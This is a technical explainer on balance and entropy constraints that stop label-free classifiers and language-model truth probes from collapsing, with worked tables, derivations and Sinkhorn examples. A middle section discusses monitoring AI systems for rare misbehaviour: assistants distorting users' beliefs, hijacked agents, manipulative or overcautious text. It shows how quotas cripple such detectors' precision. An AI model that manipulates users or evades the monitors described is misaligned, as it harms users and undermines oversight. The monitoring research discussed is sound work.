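# Class-balance and marginal-entropy constraints on label-free probes and classifiers

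## Why a classifier trained without labels needs a rule about its answers as a whole

Class-balance and marginal-entropy constraints are rules about how often a classifier gives each possible answer over a large set of inputs. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs, or statements into true and false. It is usually trained on examples that people have labelled with the right answers, and adjusted until its answers match the labels. A label-free (or unsupervised) classifier is instead trained to improve a score computed from only the inputs and its own outputs. A classifier can get the best possible value on many of these scores by giving every input the same answer, and balance constraints exist mainly to prevent this.

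One reason to do without labels is that they cost money. With language models, the labels may also be wrong. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their errors, and that a model trained on people's ratings may produce errors the raters cannot detect. They proposed instead a label-free probe, a small and usually linear classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. The probe sorts statements into true and false without anyone supplying the truth values.

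### Scoring answers that nobody has checked

Label-free objectives (the scores that training improves) commonly reward confidence, agreement, or both. A classifier usually outputs a probability, such as 0.97 for "true", and a confidence objective improves as these probabilities move toward 0 or 1. This is meant to favor classifiers that have found a real division among the inputs, because such classifiers should rarely give probabilities near one half. An agreement objective improves when the classifier gives the same answer for two versions of an input that must belong to the same class, such as two crops of one photograph or two wordings of one statement.

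The table compares four classifiers on ten statements, six true and four false, each in two wordings. One classifies every statement correctly and gives each answer a probability of 0.95. Two others each give the same answer to every statement. The last answers "true" to the five statements that mention a number, three of which are true, and "false" to the rest.

| Classifier | Confidence in its own answers | Statements whose two wordings get the same answer | Correct answers | Average probability of "true" |
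|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts correctly | 0.95 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.59 |
| "True" to everything | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.00 |
| "False" to everything | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.00 |
| "True" if a number appears | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |

Without labels, we can't measure a classifier's accuracy. Constant classifiers, which give every input the same answer, score perfectly on confidence and agreement, slightly better than the correct classifier. They are also easy to reach, because a linear probe adds a fixed number to a weighted sum of its inputs, and raising that number far enough makes every answer "true" whatever the weights are.

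Researchers call this outcome collapse, and it occurs under quite different objectives. In *Self-Labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) showed that an image network trained on its own labels can minimize its training error by putting all images in one arbitrary class, if it may choose the labels freely. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a language model label a dataset so that it could predict each label from all the others. This objective has the same degenerate solution, because identical labels are easy to predict from one another. They therefore added logical rules, for example that two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be true. That rule prevents the model from labelling every answer true, but by itself it would still permit labelling every answer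 false.

Collapse can also build up gradually. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) examines what happens when a trained medical-imaging classifier adapts to data from a new source by making its own predictions more confident.

The new data skew the model's predictions toward some classes. Training the model to make confident predictions then reinforces the classes that already dominate, and the skew grows until the model collapses.

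Training a probe only for agreement also has a degenerate solution. Burns and colleagues score a probe partly on whether its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, and a probe that assigns one half to everything satisfies this exactly. They therefore added a confidence term, which has a degenerate solution too when used alone.

Collapse does not always happen in practice. DeepCluster, which alternates between grouping images and training a network on the groups, avoids it despite having an obvious collapsed solution. Asano and colleagues attribute this to particular implementation choices. For instance, the network's features stay fixed during the grouping step, so the groups spread out to cover them. DeepCluster also samples images from small groups more often, which is effectively a balance rule.

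### Moving the rule from single answers to the average

A rule about single answers cannot prevent collapse, because "true" is an acceptable answer to any one of the ten statements. Collapse is visible only in the answers taken together. Networks train on batches, which are groups of inputs processed at the same time. The batch marginal, written p̄, is the average of the classifier's predicted probabilities over a batch, and it appears in the last column of the table. The two constant classifiers have marginals of 1.00 and 0.00, so a rule that keeps the marginal away from these extremes excludes both.

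Researchers impose such a rule in three main ways. They can add an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that is largest when the batch marginal is even across the classes. They can set a quota, a fixed number of inputs that each class must receive; Asano and colleagues require classes of equal size. Or they can subtract the mean from the activations or scores, so that a general lean toward one answer cancels out. Burns and colleagues do this to activations before fitting their probe. *The Arbitrary-Placement Problem in Entropy-Minimizing Selection, and a Residual-Entropy Formulation* (2026) cites a similar step, centering, as part of what keeps the image-training method DINO from producing constant outputs.

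*Self-Supervised Classification Network* (2021) describes an image classifier whose objective contains an assumed distribution over the classes. It proves that when this distribution is uniform, giving every input the same answer is not an optimal solution. A perfect score then requires exactly equal numbers of inputs in every class. The user can also set another distribution by hand.

The table shows that meeting an equal quota guarantees little about truth. The classifier that checks whether a statement contains a number has a marginal of exactly 0.50 and meets the quota, but half its answers are wrong. The correct classifier labels six statements true and breaks the quota. *The Arbitrary-Placement Problem* makes the related point that confidence objectives favour concentrated answers, but that concentration alone does not identify the informative answer.

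### The true share and the imposed share

The true share, π, is the proportion of inputs that belong to a class, which is 0.6 for the true statements in the example. The imposed share, q, is the proportion of inputs that a constraint forces or encourages the classifier to assign to that class. A balanced rule for two classes has q = 0.5.

A rule that fixes how often each answer appears can improve accuracy when the proportion it sets matches the true one. Language models' yes-or-no answers often lean toward one option, so Burns and colleagues moved the threshold until each answer came out half the time. This raised average accuracy over five models from 62.8% to 67.2%. Half was the right proportion because they had balanced the labels in their datasets beforehand.

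When they differ, the quota forces errors. Suppose 90 of 100 statements are true and the quota allows 50 answers of "true". At least 40 true statements must then get the answer "false", and accuracy cannot exceed 60%. In general, if π is larger than q, a fraction of at least π − q of all inputs are true ones that the classifier must call false. If q is larger, at least q − π are false ones that it must call true. Either way the error rate is at least the gap between the two shares, and so

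accuracy ≤ 1 − |q − π|.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove the underlying inequality in two lines in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. They use it to show how much accuracy a classifier must lose if it gives two groups positive decisions at the same rate when the groups' real rates differ. The lemma holds for any classifier, so a better model or more data does not raise the ceiling on accuracy.

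| True share π | Highest accuracy with q = 0.5 | Accuracy of "true" to everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 51% | 99% |

When more than 75% of the statements are true, even the best classifier under an equal quota is less accurate than one that always answers "true", which is the behavior the quota was meant to prevent. But the constant answer gives no information about any particular statement, while a classifier at its accuracy ceiling may still rank every true statement above every false one and only have its threshold in the wrong place. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, would then be perfect, and the threshold is easy to move once somebody knows where it belongs. The more serious possibility is that a wrong quota during training changes what the classifier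 learns to detect, which the ceiling does not measure. The ceiling also applies in full only to a hard quota, since an entropy bonus pulls the answers toward q without enforcing it.

For rare classes, precision (the proportion of flagged inputs that really are positive) is more informative than accuracy. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records contain misbehaviour, so the true share π is 1%, and an equal quota flags 5,000. Even if all 100 are among those flagged, precision is only 2%, with 49 false alarms for each real case. More generally, precision cannot exceed π/q when the flagged share q is larger than π, so even a small error in q matters. If π is 1% and q is 2%, accuracy can still reach 99%, but at least half of the flags are false.

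### Searches in which nobody knows the ratio

Truth probes are most useful where nobody can check the answers, which means nobody can count how many are true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, give the example of a search for malicious code, in which most of the available samples are probably harmless. They describe the probe method of Burns and colleagues as designed for balanced training sets. That method uses contrast pairs, in which each question is answered once with "yes" and once with "no", so the balance that matters is between questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no.

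A class ratio measured on one sample may be badly wrong for the next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant was distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations and for distorted actions in roughly 1 in 6,000, while mild cases appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. A quota that put half of all conversations in the 1-in-1,300 class would cap precision at about 0.15%. The rate also varied by topic, from near zero in software development to about 9.5% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic obtained these figures from classifiers it had already validated against human labels, whereas a label-free method with a quota needs the ratio before it has a classifier.

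Test sets are a poor guide to π because their makers often enrich them with the rare class. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to search real conversations for failures that nobody has listed in advance. The test set for those models contains a higher proportion of problem cases than ordinary traffic does. This is sensible for measuring detection, but the test set's proportion cannot serve as an estimate of π.

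Detectors without a quota also lose precision when the class is rare. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested language models as judges of covertly manipulative text. On one category, excessive caution, GPT-4.1 reached a precision of 0.82 when half the samples were positive. Their formula gives about 0.19 at the same error rates when 5% are positive. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), precision is at least 0.97 on a pool in which 87% of runs failed, but an estimated 0.06 at a failure rate of 1%. Users of these detectors can still raise the threshold to get fewer flags, but a quota of one half prevents this while it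 is in force.

The output also doesn't show whether the assumed ratio was right, because an equal quota splits the answers evenly whether the true share of a class is 50% or 1%. Canavan and colleagues warn that when no labels exist for a task, an inadequate method may go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

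## Maximizing the entropy of the average prediction

The entropy bonus is the entropy of the batch marginal. Entropy measures how even a set of probabilities is. For K classes with probabilities p₁ to p_K it is

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K).

With two classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 2 (about 0.693), when each class has half. These values are in nats, the unit for entropy computed with the natural logarithm.

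Researchers rarely use the bonus alone. The standard objective subtracts one entropy from another:

I = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the classifier's prediction for input i, and p̄ is the average prediction over the batch. The first term is the marginal entropy, which is highest when the classifier predicts all classes equally often. The second is the conditional entropy, which is lowest when every prediction is confident.

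Either term alone allows a degenerate solution. A classifier can maximize the marginal entropy by assigning probability one half to every statement, and it can minimize the conditional entropy by calling every statement true with certainty. The marginal entropy minus the conditional entropy is zero in both cases (0.693 − 0.693 and 0 − 0), and it is positive only if the classifier gives different predictions for different inputs. This difference, I, estimates the mutual information between inputs and answers, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the input. It reaches its maximum, ln K, only when the classifier is certain about every input and the K classes are exactly equal in size.

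### Where the objective comes from

In *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'* (1991), Bridle, Heading and MacKay proposed training an ordinary classifier without labels by maximizing the mutual information between its inputs and outputs, which they showed is the difference between the two entropies above. They called this criterion "firm but fair" because it favors decisive predictions (firm) and similar numbers of inputs in each class (fair).

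Bridle and colleagues trained a ten-class classifier on 30 points drawn from a single round cloud. The classifier divided the plane into regions with roughly equal numbers of points. The cloud contained no groups to discover, so the even division came from the objective and the form of the classifier. They warned that a poorly regularized classifier could maximize the objective with any division, however implausible, as long as its predictions were confident and spread evenly across the classes.

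*Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* (Gomes, Krause and Perona, 2010) starts from conditional entropy, which is low when the boundaries between classes avoid places where data points are dense. This is sensible if the classes are separate clumps. But without labels, classes tend to disappear, because the easiest way to keep a boundary away from the data is to remove it. Maximizing the entropy of the average prediction counteracts this. The paper also adds a penalty for complicated boundaries.

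Maximizing mutual information can also cause the opposite failure, because a classifier with enough classes can give every data point its own class. The penalty on the classifier's weights limits this fragmentation. In one test with three clusters, Gomes and colleagues started with 50 classes, and only three still contained data after training. Larger penalties typically left fewer classes in use, so with only two classes a heavy penalty could cause collapse again.

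Deep networks can represent almost any boundary, and a penalty on the size of their weights does not constrain them well. *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training* (Hu, Miyato and colleagues, 2017) kept the two entropies but replaced the weight penalty with an objective that rewards similar predictions for an input and a slightly altered copy. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this method, called IMSAT, sorted 98.4% of images correctly, compared with 58.5% for a deep network with the weight penalty.

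Ji, Vedaldi and Henriques (2018), in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, built the agreement into the mutual information itself. Their classifier receives an image and a randomly altered copy. A table records how often the image gets one class while the copy gets another, and training maximizes

I(z, z′) = H(z) − H(z|z′),

where z and z′ are the two answers. The second term is zero only when each answer can be predicted exactly from the other, so it rewards confidence and agreement together. The first term is still largest when the classes are equal. The method reached 61.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against 52.2% for the best earlier method.

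These benchmarks mostly did not test the assumption of equal classes, because six of the eight datasets that Hu and colleagues used have classes of nearly equal size. The clearest exception is a set of Reuters news stories in four classes, the largest of which holds 43% of the stories. Hu and colleagues still required the predicted shares to be equal within a small tolerance. A classifier with exactly equal predicted shares could label at most 82% of these stories correctly, and by my calculation the tolerance raises this ceiling to about 89%. IMSAT got 71.0%, below that ceiling, so the balance rule was not its only source of error. Even with the rule, it did much better than the 54.1% of k-means, a standard method that assigns each point to the nearest cluster center.

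### The bonus as a penalty for unequal classes

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise:

KL(p̄, q) = Σ p̄ₖ ln(p̄ₖ / qₖ).

Let q be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a share of 1/K. Then each term becomes p̄ₖ ln(K p̄ₖ), and the sum is ln K + Σ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ. The second part is −H(p̄), so

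H(p̄) = ln K − KL(p̄, uniform).

The entropy of the average prediction equals ln K minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the K classes. Since ln K is fixed, maximizing this entropy is the same as minimizing the divergence. The target share for each class is therefore 1/K, even though 1/K doesn't appear in the entropy formula.

Take again 100 statements of which 90 are true. The table gives the objective for six classifiers, with equal weight on the two terms.

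| Classifier | Average probability of "true" | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and certain | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Certain, but calls 40 true statements false | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Same even split, 88% confident in every answer | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.367 | 0.326 |
| Correct on 60 statements, gives one half to 40 true ones | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.277 | 0.334 |
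| "True" to everything | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One half to everything | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The correct classifier scores less than half as much as one that splits the statements evenly and gets 40 of them wrong. The gap of 0.368 nats is the KL divergence between a 90/10 split and an equal one. The even split therefore scores higher unless its average conditional entropy exceeds the correct classifier's by more than 0.368 nats, which requires its confidence to fall below about 88%. A classifier that assigns probability 0.5 to 40 of the true statements and classifies the rest correctly also scores slightly above the correct one.

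The marginal-entropy bonus depends on the average probability, not on how many statements the classifier labels true. If 90 of 100 statements were true, and a classifier gave each true statement a probability of 0.55 and each false one 0.05, the average would be one half, which maximizes the bonus. A threshold at one half would still sort all 100 correctly. The classifier reaches this maximum by being unsure about the true statements, however, and the conditional entropy term reduces its objective to 0.054.

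### Changing the weight on the marginal term

Bridle and colleagues already suggested weighting the two terms differently, after seeing fairness decline during training as firmness improved. If the marginal term has weight w, the certain even split scores 0.693w and the certain correct split scores 0.325w, so the even split scores higher for any positive w. The weight only changes how uncertain the even split's predictions must be for the correct split to score higher: their average entropy must exceed that of the correct split's predictions by more than 0.368w.

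Ji and colleagues used a weight of 1.5 on two image segmentation datasets and gained 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points. They justified the weight by the balance of the datasets and the size of their batches, which held about three million predictions for one dataset. At that weight, an even split of our 100 statements would score better unless it added more than 0.552 nats of uncertainty.

A smaller weight gives less protection against collapse. With equal weights, the objective is never negative, so a constant classifier cannot outscore the correct one. With w = 0.25, a correct classifier that is equally confident about all 100 statements needs more than about 98% confidence to outscore one that answers "true" to everything. This weight also lowers the 0.368 threshold to 0.092, so a poorly placed even split loses more easily. The right weight depends on how confident the correct classifier would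 be, which is not known beforehand.

In *Parametric Information Maximization for Generalized Category Discovery*, Chiaroni, Dolz and colleagues (2022) used labels to choose the weight. In their task, some images have labels and the others may belong to classes with no labelled examples. They found that the bonus strongly biases predictions toward balanced classes, so they tried a range of weights and kept the one that sorted the labelled images best. Their weight multiplies the conditional term and cannot exceed 1, so the marginal term always counts at least as much as the conditional term. Lowering the weight reduces the pressure to make confident predictions.

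On Herbarium19, a dataset with very unequal classes, their method reached 42.3% accuracy, compared with 40.1% for a version of the 2010 method adapted to use labels. The gains were larger on a bird dataset (52.3% to 62.7%) and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (74.4% to 83.1%), neither of which they single out as imbalanced. This suggests that much of the improvement came from something other than handling unequal classes. A label-free probe could not use the method, because choosing the weight requires labels. Another adjustment, alpha-entropy, changes the entropy formula to tolerate unequal classes better.

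### Putting another ratio in place of equal classes

The KL form suggests a more direct remedy. Gomes and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with a reference distribution D that the user chooses, so that training maximizes

−(average of H(pᵢ)) − KL(p̄, D) − penalty on the weights.

They gave the example of clusters whose sizes follow a power law, with a few large ones and many small ones. The user can fix D or adjust its parameters during training, though estimating the right proportions without labels is a separate problem.

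When D is 90% true and 10% false, the correct classifier in the example has no penalty and the even split has a penalty of 0.511 nats. But setting the right ratio also weakens the protection against collapse, because a classifier that answers "true" to everything now has an average prediction close to the target. The table shows the penalty for three marginals. Its last column reverses the order of the two distributions in the divergence.

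| Share of "true" answers | KL(p̄, uniform) | KL(p̄, D), D = 90/10 | KL(D, p̄), D = 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.511 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.105 | infinite |

With a 90/10 class ratio, the usual form of the penalty is only 0.105 nats when the classifier collapses onto the larger class. A correct classifier that is equally sure of every answer must therefore be about 98% confident to achieve a lower loss. Zhang and Boykov (2023), in *Discriminative Entropy Clustering and its Relation to K-means and SVM*, pointed out this weakness with the same example and recommended the reversed form, which makes the penalty infinite whenever a class is empty. The correct split still has zero penalty, so the user can specify an unequal ratio without leaving collapse only lightly penalized.

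*Turtle Shell Clustering* (Neal, McNicholas and White, 2026) adds a closely related penalty to the 2010 objective to sort cells measured by flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that records properties of individual cells. Immunologists often draw the boundaries between cell populations by hand, and different researchers can get different results from the same data. The penalty is on the logarithms of the cluster proportions. Up to a constant and a scaling factor, it equals the reversed KL divergence from equal proportions, so it also favors clusters of similar size. The method then deletes clusters below a chosen minimum, such as 1% of the data or ten cells. With the 1% setting, a real cell population smaller than that would be absorbed into other clusters.

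A penalty does not guarantee that the classifier's answers end up near the chosen ratio. In preliminary experiments, Hu and colleagues found that the predicted shares could remain far from the specified ones. They therefore required the KL divergence between the two to stay within a small tolerance. They train the network with a modest weight on any excess over the tolerance, then repeat with larger weights until the constraint holds. Their clustering experiments all used equal shares.

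Measuring the shares on batches makes this penalty stricter. A batch rarely has exactly the proportions of the whole dataset, and Hu and colleagues showed that the KL divergence measured on batches is, on average, at least as large as the true one. A classifier whose answers match the chosen ratio overall still incurs a small penalty on most batches, especially when there are many classes. With 100 equal classes and their batches of 250, each class has only 2.5 members per batch on average.

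### Why regularization decides which split wins

In the 90/10 example, the correct split can be the optimum only if every even split is noticeably less confident. A flexible classifier can make an even split just as confident. Suppose a linear probe gives a statement a score of 0.5, which is a probability of 0.62 for "true". Multiplying the probe's weights and added constant by ten raises the score to 5 and the probability to 0.993 without changing any answer. The same rescaling makes any split confident, as long as no input lies exactly on the boundary.

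A linear boundary cannot produce every split when there are many inputs and few dimensions. But language model activations often have thousands of dimensions, so with a few hundred statements a linear probe can usually produce any assignment of answers. The objective then gives the same score to a true division and an arbitrary one with the same class sizes, and it ranks an arbitrary even division above a correct uneven one.

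Ohl, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering*, fitted a classifier to 100 points in three clumps. The classifier had separate adjustable probabilities for every point, so nothing made it treat neighboring points alike. Maximizing mutual information gave each class a third of the points, regardless of where they lay. They also showed that, for two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, a sharp boundary in the wrong place has nearly the same mutual information as one in the right place if both divide the data evenly.

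They attributed this to the KL divergence inside mutual information, which does not depend on the distance between data points. They replaced it with measures that do, such as the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one cluster's points would have to move to match another distribution. On MNIST with ten clusters, one Wasserstein version scored 0.471 on the adjusted Rand index, while mutual information scored 0.320. On this index, 0 means no relation to the real classes and 1 means perfect agreement. With a different network, the scores were 0.463 and 0.138.

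In another of their tests, with four clusters, one of which contained extreme outliers, mutual information did as well as any of the alternatives. The network's bias toward simple boundaries was apparently enough there. The alternatives also depend on a suitable distance. On CIFAR-10, none of them scored above 0.05 when comparing raw pixels, but the best reached 0.157 with features from a network that had already learned to recognize similar images. The alternatives also don't force the network to use every cluster, so one run used only four of the five available. With two classes, leaving one unused would amount to collapse.

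Zhang and Boykov studied a penalty on the squared norm of a linear classifier's weights. They proved that, as the penalty's coefficient becomes very small, minimizing the penalty together with the conditional entropy leads to the split with the widest gap between its two sides. The comparison covers all splits that a linear boundary can produce and a balance rule allows. The widest gap wins because a point's uncertainty depends on its distance from the boundary multiplied by the norm of the weights. If the gap halves, the weights must double to give the same confidence, which quadruples the penalty.

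This favors natural divisions, but the theorem requires the penalty, which many entropy clustering methods omit. The theorem's penalty also excludes the classifier's added constant, so moving the threshold does not in itself increase it. The standard penalty in neural network training often includes that constant. Most importantly, the theorem compares only the splits that the balance rule allows. If the rule allows only even splits, the result is the even split with the widest gap, and the correct 90/10 split is excluded. Zhang and Boykov say the guarantee becomes less clear if the rule is soft and the classifier can trade balance for confidence.

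Agreement between altered copies of an input is another regularizer, and its effect depends on the alterations. Hu and colleagues tested IMSAT on 100 types of handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. It sorted 24.0% of the images correctly when the copies had small worst-case changes to the pixels, and 70.0% when it also had to agree on rotated, shifted and stretched copies. Both versions assumed balanced classes, which was correct for this dataset, so the improvement came from the researchers' knowledge that these distortions do not change which character an image shows.

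For statements, the corresponding alteration is rewording. Rewording would not rule out the classifier that checks for a number, since most rewordings leave its answers unchanged.

### Requiring variation instead of balance

A classifier can also avoid collapse through a penalty that applies when the standard deviation of its outputs across a batch falls below a minimum. Researchers commonly apply this penalty to a network's internal features rather than to class probabilities. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that the collapsed solution is not optimal for a training objective containing such a term. When all inputs get the same features, the variance is zero and the penalty is nearly at its maximum. The penalty disappears once every feature varies enough.

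The same rule can apply to the probability of "true". If a classifier outputs 1 for a share p̄ of the inputs and 0 for the rest, the variance of its outputs is p̄(1 − p̄). At p̄ = 0.9 the variance is 0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.3. A standard deviation floor of 0.3 therefore allows any share from 0.1 to 0.9, while the entropy bonus penalizes every share except one half.

| Share of "true" answers | Standard deviation | Penalty with a floor of 0.3 | Entropy lost compared with an even split |
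|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.46 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

The entropy bonus also pushes harder as the answers become more lopsided. At 90% true, changing one more answer in 100 to "false" raises the entropy by about 0.021 nats, and near an even split the gain is close to zero. The variance floor has no effect within its allowed range, but it also rules out a classifier that outputs one half for every input, since those outputs do not vary.

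The floor requires assuming only how small a class could plausibly be, not the exact ratio. This weaker assumption is easier to defend when the ratio is uncertain, but it makes the choice of classifier depend more on the other terms. A classifier that answers "false" to 30 arbitrary statements satisfies the floor as well as the correct classifier does, and the variance penalty does not favor either one.

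*Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) spreads out a network's features without using classes, by maximizing the features' entropy under a limit on their scale. Its predecessors SwAV, DINO and MSN balance images across a fixed number of learned reference points. Without those points, the method has no class sizes to equalize, but the form of the scale limit still determines which distribution of features scores best. A truth probe cannot use this approach because it has to produce two classes.

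Rare classes remain difficult for a variance floor. If 1% of inputs are positive, the floor must be slightly below 0.1 to accept the correct answers, and a classifier that flags one input in 100 at random also passes. Small batches are also a problem, because a random batch of 100 inputs contains no positives about 37% of the time. On those batches, the correct classifier gives every input the same answer and receives the full penalty for collapse.

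## Forcing equal-sized classes with Sinkhorn balancing

An entropy bonus discourages uneven answers, but a classifier can still give them if they improve the rest of the objective enough. A hard quota on class sizes rules them out. SeLa, a self-labelling method for images by Asano and colleagues, enforces such a quota with Sinkhorn balancing, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table of predictions until both have the required totals.

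### From a loss that collapses to a transport problem

An image network gives each image i a probability p(y | i) for each of K labels. When people have supplied the labels yᵢ for N images, training minimizes the cross-entropy

E = −(1/N) Σ ln p(yᵢ | i),

which is small when the network gives every image's label a high probability. SeLa has no human labels, so it minimizes E over the labels as well as the network. The collapsed solution brings E to zero, so Asano and colleagues require each label to cover exactly N/K images.

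Suppose a probe gives four statements probabilities of truth of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the first three are true. Without a quota, the labels that minimize cross-entropy are the correct ones, with a total of 0.79 nats. A quota of two true and two false labels means that one of the first three must be labelled false. Relabelling the third statement adds the least cross-entropy and raises the total to 1.64 nats. The increase of 0.85 is ln(0.7/0.3), that statement's log-odds. In general, an equal quota relabels the statements closest to the threshold first.

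Only six labellings of four statements satisfy the quota, so we can check them all. For a large dataset, Asano and colleagues treat the choice of labels as an optimal transport problem, which asks for the cheapest way to move goods from sources to destinations. Each image supplies 1/N of the goods, each label must receive 1/K, and sending image i to label y costs −ln p(y | i). The shipping plan is a table Q with one row per label and one column per image. The best plan minimizes

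Σ Q(y,i) × (−ln P(y,i)),

where P holds the network's probabilities divided by N. Every row of Q must sum to 1/K and every column to 1/N.

This version lets an image split its share between several labels, which turns the search into a linear program, a standard problem with reliable solvers. When N is a multiple of K, solving it still gives each image a single label, so allowing splits loses nothing. But with 3,000 labels, the table for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, has 3.6 billion entries, and ordinary transport solvers are too slow at that size.

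The remedy comes from Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, who added an entropy term to the transport problem and found that a simple rescaling procedure then solves it several orders of magnitude faster. In SeLa, the extra term is

(1/λ) × KL(Q, even spread),

where the "even spread" is the plan that divides every image equally among all labels. A large λ makes this term negligible and brings back the original problem, while a small λ pulls every image toward the even spread.

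Setting the derivative to zero, with the row and column totals as constraints, shows that ln Q(y,i) equals λ ln P(y,i) plus one number that depends only on the label and another that depends only on the image. Therefore

Q(y,i) = α(y) × P(y,i)^λ × β(i).

Sinkhorn balancing only needs to find one factor for each row and one for each column. It sets the row factors to give the rows the right totals, which disturbs the column totals. It then corrects the columns, which disturbs the rows a little less, and repeats. With λ = 25, Asano and colleagues balanced all of ImageNet within two minutes on a GPU.

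### Balancing four statements by hand

To make the totals easier to follow, each of the four columns should sum to 1 and each of the two rows to 2. The "true" row starts as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, which sums to 2.5. The "false" row starts as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, which sums to 1.5. This example uses λ = 1.

The row step multiplies the "true" row by 2/2.5 = 0.8 and the "false" row by 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33. Both rows now sum to 2, but the columns sum to 0.85, 0.91, 0.96 and 1.28. The column step divides each column by its sum. The "true" row now sums to 2.20, so the two steps are repeated.

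| "True" row | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 2.50 |
| After 1 round | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 2.20 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 2.07 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 2.02 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 2.00 |

With two classes, the whole procedure multiplies every statement's odds of being true by the same number, which is about 0.45 here. The row step changes all the odds by the same factor, and the column step leaves them unchanged because it multiplies both entries of a column by the same number. The third statement's odds fall from 2.33 to 1.04, which is a probability of 0.51.

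Balancing two classes is therefore equivalent to moving the threshold. It keeps the statements in the same order, so AUROC stays the same.

The exponent λ determines how strongly the quota affects borderline statements. It multiplies each statement's log-odds by λ before the common shift.

| Exponent λ | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
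| 2 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With an exponent of 1, the four probabilities average exactly one half, and each is still on the correct side of it. With an exponent of 3, the third statement, which is true, gets a probability of 0.33. With SeLa's exponent of 25, it gets about 0.001, which is practically a "false" label.

These numbers are training targets, so an error can grow with each round of labeling. If the network learns each set of targets exactly and then relabels the statements with an exponent of 3, the third statement's probability goes from 0.70 to 0.33, then to 0.08, and then below 0.001. With an exponent of 1, the second round would change nothing, because the first set of targets is already balanced.

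A real network rarely fits its targets exactly. It can move toward them by shifting its threshold, which is easy to undo later, or by starting to use another feature that separates the third statement from the first two, in which case it no longer detects truth alone.

### What SeLa's labels are for

SeLa alternates between training the network on the current labels with ordinary cross-entropy and computing new balanced labels from the network's new predictions. Both steps lower the same objective, so the process converges to a local optimum. Asano and colleagues contrast this with DeepCluster, which has no single objective. Equal-sized classes also maximize mutual information, so the equal-size constraint enforces a balance that the entropy objective already favors.

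The labels must keep changing for this to work. Asano and colleagues measured the quality of a network's features by training linear classifiers on them with human labels. The best classifier reached only 20.8% accuracy on ImageNet when the network kept its random starting labels, but 44.7% when the labels were updated 80 times over 160 passes through the data. Using ten different labellings at once raised accuracy from 51.8% to 61.5% on a larger network, ResNet-50. Images can be reasonably grouped in many ways, such as by color or by type of object, and ten labellings can capture more of these groupings than one.

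SeLa's labels matched the human-assigned classes only loosely. Late in training, the purest clusters contained almost only one class, but the average cluster was as mixed as one containing 66 classes in equal parts. SeLa uses its labels to train features, and a supervised classifier then gives the answers, whereas a truth probe's balanced output is itself the answer.

### Balancing one batch at a time

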